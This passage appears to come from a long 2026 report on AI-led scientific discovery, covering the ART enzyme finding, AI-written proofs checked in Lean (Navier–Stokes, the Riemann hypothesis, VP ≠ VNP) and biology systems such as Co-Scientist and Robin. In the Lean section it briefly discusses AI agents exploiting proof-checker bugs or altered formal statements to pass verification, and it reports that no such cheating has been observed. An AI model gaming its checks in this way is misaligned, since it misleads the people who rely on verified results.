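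The rough measure from the battery example also favours Claude. Its agents narrowed about 200,000 enzyme clusters to 19 reports, a factor of more than 10,000, and people then chose one of them. But people had chosen the enzyme family and the database, and they directed the later analysis and did the experiments, so ART is not an autonomous discovery in this report's sense. "AI-led discovery" fits the evidence better, provided the answer did not leak. Amodei's phrase, "Claude-led discovery", means much the same.

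The evidence for the array is strong because anyone with the DNA sequences can check for it. Mestre's complaint also supports the finding. If his team independently found the same repeats, they are more likely to be real, but Claude is less likely to have found them first.

The evidence for anything more is weak. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and said they do not demonstrate gene editing or show how the system works. Anthropic posted the paper on 11 October on bioRxiv, a website for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Zhang's opinion is valuable because he knows the field, but Anthropic asked for it and quoted it in its own announcement, so tests by a second laboratory would be a better check.

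In Li's terms, the evidence supports the claim that some jumbo phages carry a reverse transcriptase next to a partner gene and an array of repeats, and that at least one phage turns the array into large amounts of short RNA. It does not support the claim that ART is a new gene-editing tool.

**Communication.** The announcement and Amodei were both open about the function being unknown. Anthropic was less careful in describing who did what. The announcement said Anthropic's scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", which leaves out the analysis they directed in the second phase. Amodei was more accurate when he wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

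That qualification did reach some of the public. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, told *Smithsonian* readers that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". The announcement also rounded the figures, harmlessly, to 950 agents, 210 million tokens and 21 hours.

An agent found ART while following a side lead, so it would be worth repeating the search to see how often ART turns up. Each repeat would take less than a day, so Anthropic could run the same brief 20 times. If only one search in 20 finds ART, Claude got lucky, although the discovery would be just as real. If most of them do, the method could be useful for many other enzymes. *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects searches like this to reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours.

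That expectation also depends on the other 18 reports. If ten of them describe real systems that nobody had noticed, the search would have produced a new system every two hours. If all 18 are known systems or mistakes, biologists would have to check 19 reports for each good one, and would save less time than the speed of the search suggests. Anthropic described ART as coming from "one of our first research programs", so a full count would include any other programs that found nothing.

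**Leaked answers.** Mestre's work could have reached the search by two routes, and Anthropic's reply mainly addresses one. Anthropic denies that Claude trained on users' conversations or that the company's biologists could read them. If that is true, his drafts did not leak through Claude.

But knowledge also spreads among scientists through talks and conversations, as Shipman's remark suggests. A biologist who had heard that some phage enzymes looked odd might choose reverse transcriptases as a test case without thinking of the choice as a hint. It would have been a weak hint, because it still left 200,000 clusters to search. Mentioning jumbo phages or repeats in the prompt would have been a much stronger one.

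The agent's own notes cannot settle the matter. They show it reacting to the DNA in front of it, but a model can be influenced by its training without writing anything about it. Several checks would give better evidence:

- Anthropic could publish every instruction that it gave the agents.
- An outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's sequences and for the word "jumbotrons" in connection with phages.
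- Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training data ends before Mestre's team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If that model found ART, the idea could not have come from those conversations.
- Mestre could give the auditor his dated drafts, so that somebody neutral could compare the two findings.

Even a perfect score would not make ART a Nobel-level result today. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks an agent using its own judgement about what mattered in the data is a real change, but says that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". CRISPR's history supports this, since the Nobel Prize was for the editing tool and not for noticing the repeats. ART is at the stage CRISPR had reached in the 1980s, and most odd patterns in DNA never become anything like CRISPR.

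### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes data

Buckmaster has asked whether private Codex sessions helped shape OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a similar question that also remains open. The answer would not affect whether the proof is correct, but if the decisive idea came from a mathematician's unpublished notes, the discovery would be AI-assisted rather than AI-led.

A resemblance between the proof and somebody's notes would be only weak evidence of a leak, because mathematicians who read the same papers often try the same approach. Shared oddities, such as an unnecessary assumption, an unusual constant or a mistake, would be much stronger evidence.

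It works less well for the enzyme, because two teams that look at the same phage will see the same repeats even if neither has heard of the other. The training records matter more here, and only Anthropic has them.

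## What AI has achieved in mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI could soon produce a Nobel-level result, although a proof alone would rarely count as one. Between September and December 2026, AI systems proved five results that specialists had wanted for years, one of them since 1859.

The best results had been much smaller 18 months earlier. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues had tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and a scorer keeps the best ones, on 67 math problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them and matched it on another 36. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

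| Problem | Announced in 2026 | Result | Who ran the AI | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | A smoothly pushed fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time | OpenAI | Chose the problem, organised the agents and passed ideas between groups |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Early November | True | Physical Superintelligence, a startup | Built the research system, then worked through the proof |
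| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | True | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Found the starting analogy and steered the work |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | True | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Supplied the question; AI wrote the proofs |
| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | The answer is no | Anthropic | Confirmed the argument |

### How a model finds a proof

An AI agent working on an open problem tries one approach after another, often on a simple case first, and most approaches fail. When part of an argument holds up, the agent keeps it as a lemma, a small result that later steps can use, and works on what is still unproved.

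OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how thousands of agents did this together:

1. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
2. The agents ran code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchanged messages within their group.
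3. Staff also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a version for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours.
4. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the frictionless solution.
5. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean and verifying it.

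The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 100 billion words, on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The company had started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, so this was one success among several attempts. OpenAI took agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so those attempts were not full tests.

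The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took an expert months of repeated work with Claude, but AI results can require far less human effort. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that most of the results in a large batch OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

### How Lean checks a proof

People write proofs for Lean as computer code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, they first need to define an even number as twice some whole number. If *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, the proof has to provide a whole number that gives *a* + *b* when doubled. That number is *m* + *n*, and the proof cites the rule that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

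Mathematicians who write formal proofs in Lean can build on a shared library called Mathlib. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. That proof took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Mathematicians can now use AI to write formal proofs of the results in their own papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, links to instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model.

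A proof described as "checked in Lean" can still establish less than it seems to. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives four questions to ask about a proof, especially one written by AI.

1. **Does the formal statement match the intended one?** Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a version in Lean that looks right but allows zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
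2. **Does the code compile?** Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines about Fermat, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.
3. **Does it prove that exact statement?** Code can change a definition somewhere along the way and make the theorem trivial.
4. **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** A mistake in the kernel could let a false proof through.

OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary.

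The fourth question became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports knowing of no AI agent that tried to cheat by exploiting such a bug without being told to. The Lean community nevertheless has 36 checkers whose results people can compare, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

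Another problem is that a formal proof may not match the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found this mismatch between OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes and its written proof. The theorem is still true, because Lean accepted a proof of it, but that does not show that the argument people read in the manuscript is correct.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, with the units chosen to make that density 1, they are

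∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (its internal friction) and *f* any outside force. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. Either a proof that this never happens or an example in which it does would solve the official prize problem. The example may include an outside force, but the force must be smooth, with no jumps, kinks or infinities.

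It is easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit and use the equation to calculate the force needed to produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too, which makes the example uninteresting. OpenAI's agents found a shrinking, stretching vortex in which the large terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The fluid starts at rest, and its total energy stays finite.

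Much of the strategy came from people. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built blowups from an infinite series of layers, but the force they used was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize. In a post about a related proof, Tao (2026) explained that each layer is a small, rapid ripple added to the existing flow, and the slower motion amplifies it until it takes over. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and a rival pair, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story.

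So the result is an AI-led discovery if the decisive idea was how to make the force smooth, but an AI-assisted one if the decisive idea was the layers. This sets aside whether private Codex sessions helped, which is unresolved.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a blowup can happen in a fluid with no outside force, which is a stronger result than a blowup with one. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. People had expected this approach to work. They used AI heavily, and the proof has a Lean version.

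### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, it is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that these other points all have real part ½, which puts them on a single line.

The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating that count, gives a figure about 38,000 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion has to be below about 1.1 million, and for higher limits it can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the limit. Mathematicians had published thousands of results that assumed the hypothesis was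 true.

Only months earlier, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that a research version could not find a proof but had raised the known minimum share of the points that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

The successful attempt began on 6 October with a mathematical result from OpenAI and reached the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. He constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts *m* times, there are at most *D*/*m* solutions. The difficulty is that a repeated zero has no obvious meaning for whole numbers.

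Alpöge says he thought of combining two approaches that worked in a toy version of the problem, and found the right setting to try them. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn objects from one part of number theory into objects from another. To study primes up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote in a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The term "AI-led discovery" fits because he credits Claude with the decisive idea, although an expert chose the direction.

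The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was published as 17 million lines of Lean code containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

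Nobody could explain the whole argument at that point. A prose version drafted with Claude had grown to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it. He expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis and Masullo's draft does not, though the draft is far easier to read.

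### VP ≠ VNP, worked through

This theorem is about the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which have almost the same formula. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10.

The determinant and the permanent of an *n*×*n* matrix are both sums of products. Each product takes one entry from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 3×3 matrix has six products, a 10×10 matrix has 3,628,800, and a 30×30 matrix has more than 10³².

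A computer can find the determinant faster by repeatedly subtracting a multiple of one row from another, which leaves the determinant unchanged, until every entry below the diagonal is zero. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. In the example, subtracting three times the top row from the bottom row gives (1, 2) and (0, −2), so the determinant is 1 × −2 = −2, as before.

The same step changes the permanent from 10 to −2. In general, adding *t* times the top row to the bottom row adds *tab* to each of the two products. These extra terms cancel in the determinant because it subtracts one product from the other, but the permanent adds the products, so it changes by 2*tab*. Here *t* = −3, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so the change is −12.

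Without that cancellation, the best general methods known for the permanent are much slower:

| Size of matrix | Determinant: multiplications, roughly | Permanent: operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 330 | 10,000 |
| 30×30 | 9,000 | 32 billion |
| 100×100 | 330,000 | 10³² |

A computer doing a billion operations a second would take less than a millisecond to compute the determinant of a 100×100 matrix and about four quadrillion years to compute its permanent.

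The table shows only that nobody had found a good shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant asked, in effect, whether one exists. His question was whether two classes of quantities, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains those, such as the determinant, that can be computed with additions and multiplications in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. VNP appears to be larger and includes the permanent. Proving that the two classes differ is hard because the proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has imagined.

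On 23 November, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI followed with its own. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The more famous question of whether P equals NP is still open. In that problem, a computer can manipulate the individual digits of a number in any way, so a proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out many more shortcuts.

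### A limit on quantum computers and a five-page counterexample

Quantum computers can solve some problems with far fewer queries to the input than ordinary computers, at least when the input has a hidden pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that the advantage is much smaller for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

If a quantum computer reads its input *T* times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial and look for the next influential bit. After a moderate number of reads, the polynomial would vary little, so the ordinary computer could estimate the quantum computer's answer on most inputs.

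The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that Physical Superintelligence's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Lean has certified the proof. Human experts have also gone through and understood it, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

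The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics, maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point at zero, into itself. In three dimensions, for example, a rotation about a vertical axis moves most directions but maps the axis and the horizontal plane to themselves, so both are invariant subspaces.

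An internal Anthropic model built a transformation that has no nontrivial invariant subspace. The paper is five pages long and signed by Claude. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and proof checkers accepted a formal version. This result and the conjecture about quantum computers are evidence against the idea that AI succeeds only by producing proofs too long for people to read.

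### Where progress is slower

An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Number theorists look for rational solutions, in which *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. One is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another solution, *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. Repeating steps like this produces infinitely many solutions from the first one, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions, and so on.

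Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They did not settle the main question of whether ranks can grow forever, because another record curve cannot show that there is no maximum. Showing that would take a new idea, which AI has not supplied here, although it did supply one for the Riemann hypothesis in the same months. Success on one famous problem is therefore a poor guide to how soon the next will be solved, even within number theory.

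### Results in theoretical physics

Physics offers fewer examples, and they are more modest. In one, Matt von Hippel, a physicist who writes the 4gravitons blog, challenged AI to calculate a nine-loop amplitude, and a solution arrived a month later. An amplitude is a quantity physicists use to predict how particles will scatter off each other. They calculate it in stages called loops, each of which allows for more complicated ways in which particles can briefly appear and vanish. Every extra loop makes the answer more precise and the calculation much longer.

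The task had some of the advantages of mathematics, because physicists can reject most wrong answers without an experiment. An amplitude has to satisfy known conditions, such as turning into a simpler amplitude as one particle's energy falls to zero. But nine loops is far more precision than any current experiment can test, so this feat of calculation doesn't establish a new fact about particles.

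OpenAI had announced a physics formula of its own in February 2026, and its press release said the formula had been "verified analytically" against a standard rule for calculating how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), David Michael Roberts explained that physicists use "verified analytically" to mean a real mathematical derivation. Readers there concluded that the proof was probably in ordinary language rather than in Lean. That is normal in physics, but it means the check was only as reliable as the people or model that did it.

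The best-documented case of collaboration involves Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Francesco Zamponi. In 2014 they were studying jamming, in which a loose material such as sand becomes rigid without forming a crystal. Two numbers in their model, *a* and *b*, always added to 1 in their calculations. This suggested that two different theories described the same thing, but nobody could prove it.

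The two physicists asked Claude to reproduce some old calculations, which it did, and then to prove that *a* + *b* = 1. According to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026), it soon found an approach that Zamponi called essentially correct. The proof contained errors, and the physicists corrected and checked it repeatedly. The work took about 40 exchanges with the model, and a peer-reviewed journal published the result on 1 July.

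The pattern had a simple explanation, not the deep new principle Parisi and Zamponi had expected, and they had overlooked it for more than ten years. This supports the argument that existing work contains unnoticed discoveries. Claude supplied the decisive idea, so the proof was AI-led, but Parisi and Zamponi had found the pattern and recognized that a flawed proof was worth repairing.

### Why theory prizes wait for experiments

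In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, proposed a mechanism that gives certain particles their mass. Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Physicists had to build the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, before two experiments found that particle in 2012. Higgs and Englert won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2013, two years after Brout died.

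According to the prize citation, the mechanism "recently was confirmed through the discovery of the predicted fundamental particle". The theory had been mathematically sound for 48 years, and most physicists expected it to be right, but other explanations of mass were also mathematically sound. Only an experiment could show which one described the real world. Even if an AI system had written the 1964 papers in an afternoon, confirmation would still have had to wait for the collider.

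Roger Penrose comes closest to an exception. He won half of the 2020 physics prize for a 1965 proof that general relativity predicts black holes under very broad conditions. An AI system could plausibly produce a theorem like that. But the prize came 55 years later, after experiments had repeatedly confirmed general relativity. The other half went to two astronomers who found a huge, invisible mass at the centre of our galaxy.

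Quantum gravity, the subject of an AI-assisted preprint in November 2026, is much harder to test. Physicists expect its effects to become strong at around 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider's collisions. Even a correct theory would have no realistic chance of a Nobel Prize unless it also predicted something that astronomers can see or a smaller experiment can measure.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

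The best argument that success in mathematics will carry over to other sciences is that these systems are general. Unlike AlphaFold, which could only predict protein structures, the kind of model that proves theorems can also write code, read papers and analyse data. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes had to try different approaches, drop the ones that failed and build on partial results, as scientists do when they work on a theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, says the Riemann proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A system that can combine ideas from so many specialities might do the same in chemistry or biology, where specialists find it just as hard to keep up with each other's work.

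Physics and mathematics also overlap. The jamming problem came from physics but needed a proof, and Claude could help with it as with any other proof. Other theories probably contain similar gaps.

The main reason for doubt is that science has no equivalent of a proof checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, said after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", as Mowshowitz quotes him. Scientific claims can seldom be tested that definitively. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 explanations for a disease and one of them is right. A laboratory test that wrongly passes 5% of false explanations would let through about 500 false ones. Repeating the test on those that passed would leave about 25, and a third round would leave about one. The three rounds would take more than 10,500 experiments, and the true explanation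 could also fail one of them by chance.

A proof also doesn't establish whether its starting assumptions are true of the world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, although real fluids are made of molecules. In a blowup the fluid would eventually move faster than light, which is impossible, so the theorem shows where the equations stop describing real fluids rather than a new kind of motion that someone could look for in a tank of water. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the problem either way would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, because they already know from experience how well their methods work.

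Both arguments suggest that AI will do best where scientists have a quick substitute for a proof checker. Simulations can serve as one when the underlying equations are reliable, as they often are in chemistry. So can large collections of past measurements, as they did for AlphaFold. No such substitute exists for a question such as what causes Alzheimer's disease, so someone would have to do the experiments.

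## What AI has found in biology, chemistry and medicine

Apart from AlphaFold's protein structures, AI has yet to produce anything close to a Nobel-level result in biology, chemistry or medicine. Its best results so far are new uses for existing drugs, proteins that stick to a chosen target, and a lung drug that entered its final stage of trials in September 2026. Some of this work points to a possible new explanation of how a disease develops. Such a finding could become much more important, but there is still little evidence for it.

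### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Co-Scientist is a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding a drug for a particular cancer, and any constraints. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe what happens next. Several agents, all built on Google's Gemini model, share the work:

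1. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a scientific debate.
2. A reflection agent looks for flaws and uses web search to check whether each idea is plausible and new.
3. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time.
4. An evolution agent improves the best hypotheses, which then go back into the tournament.
5. A meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses and passes them on to the other agents.

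The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, like a chess player's. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating *A* beats one with rating *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead wins about three times out of four.

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings of its own best hypotheses kept rising as it used more computing time. This is weak evidence that the ideas improved, because the system was judging its own work. Biologists also ranked its output against that of three ordinary AI models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The biologists rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Laboratory tests are much better evidence of the ideas' quality than any of these scores.

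### Co-Scientist's laboratory tests

The largest set of tests was on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Google's researchers had Co-Scientist consider the roughly 78,000 possible pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. Oncologists looked at 30 of its top suggestions for leukaemia and chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

The most potent was binimetinib, a skin cancer drug that doctors had already tried, with limited success, in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed leukaemia patients instead.

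The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other scientists had studied in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6. The table shows how much KIRA6 was needed to halve the growth of each type of cell.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
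| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
| Control cells without leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

KIRA6 looks promising against KG-1a because harming the control cells as much takes 18 times the dose. It looks useless against HL-60 and MOLM-13 because a dose that halved their growth would harm the control cells more than the cancer cells. One success in three is also hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs that oncologists chose on their own would have worked.

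Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Researchers use a combination index, *a*/*A* + *b*/*B*, to measure how well two drugs work together. *A* and *B* are the doses that have a certain effect separately, and *a* and *b* are the doses that have the same effect together. If 10 units of one drug, 100 units of another, or 3 units of the first with 30 of the second would kill half the cells, the index is 3/10 + 30/100 = 0.6. An index below 1 means the drugs work better together. Most of the combinations had an index below 1 in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some of the drugs interfered with each other.

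A second project was on liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the liver. Co-Scientist suggested proteins that control which genes are active, and experts chose three of its hypotheses. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment. The finding is more a useful lead than a surprise, because researchers had known since the 1990s that drugs of this type can hold back the liver cells that form scars.

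The third project was about how bacteria share genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these genes travel on pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build a protein shell but not the tail needed to inject DNA into a new cell. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how the same cf-PICIs reach different species of bacteria, but had not published the answer when they gave Co-Scientist the question. Two days later, its top hypothesis was correct: cf-PICIs use tails from several kinds of phage, and each kind of tail fits different bacteria.

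This result involved the most impressive reasoning of the three, but the researchers already knew it. The problem was also easier than it sounds, because the same group had published evidence in 2023 that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The remaining step was to realise that they use tails from different phages to reach new species.

Experts set the goals, guided the system and chose which ideas to test, and the scientists who led the liver and bacteria projects co-authored Google's paper. Gottweis and colleagues call the validation preliminary and warn that a drug that kills cells in a dish may fail in a patient. The system relies on open-access papers and has access to few negative results, so it may recommend an idea that another laboratory has tried without success and never reported.

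### Robin and a common cause of blindness

Robin, from Sam Rodriques's laboratory FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist because it also analyses the experimental results. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search and summarise the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data. The agents ran on models from early 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia.

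Researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows and digests the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more of the tips, and proposed candidates. Researchers tested the candidates on cells and gave the data to Finch, which analyses the same data several times independently and reports the findings the analyses share. Robin then used the results to suggest the next experiments. Researchers also checked its analysis, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

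The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma, another eye disease. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, reports that the tests included cells taken directly from human eyes. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second drug that worked, KL001, and a possible mechanism for ripasudil. Robin had proposed measuring which genes became more active in treated cells, and one was ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. If ripasudil works by switching on this pump, better drugs could target the pump directly.

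Ripasudil is a known drug with a proposed new use, which probably qualifies as an AI-led discovery because Robin supplied both the strategy and the drug. FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* called it the laboratory's "first AI-generated discovery". A 2025 preprint described ripasudil as "a novel treatment", but the abstract of the 2026 *Nature* paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), more cautiously describes "promising therapeutic candidates". The later description is accurate, because nobody had shown that ripasudil saves anyone's sight.

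Some people thought Robin's idea was obvious in retrospect. Robin's developers admitted in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that it was not a "move-37" moment. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 in a 2016 game of Go, which it went on to win.

### Claude's protein binders

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking or activating it. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and designing one used to take specialists weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, had designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. A 16th target clumped together in the laboratory and gave no usable results.

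Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run a design project. According to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, about a third of the prompt was scientific guidance, and the rest was about managing time, computing power and a team of agents. It did not tell Claude which part of any target to bind. For each target, Claude then went through these steps:

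1. It read about the target and chose a part of its surface.
2. It installed public design programs and used them to generate shapes that might fit there.
3. It used other programs to find amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes.
4. It discarded sequences that were too similar to known proteins or to each other.
5. It used structure-prediction programs to estimate which designs would attach to the target, and tried to improve the best ones.
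6. It delivered 30 designs in order of promise.

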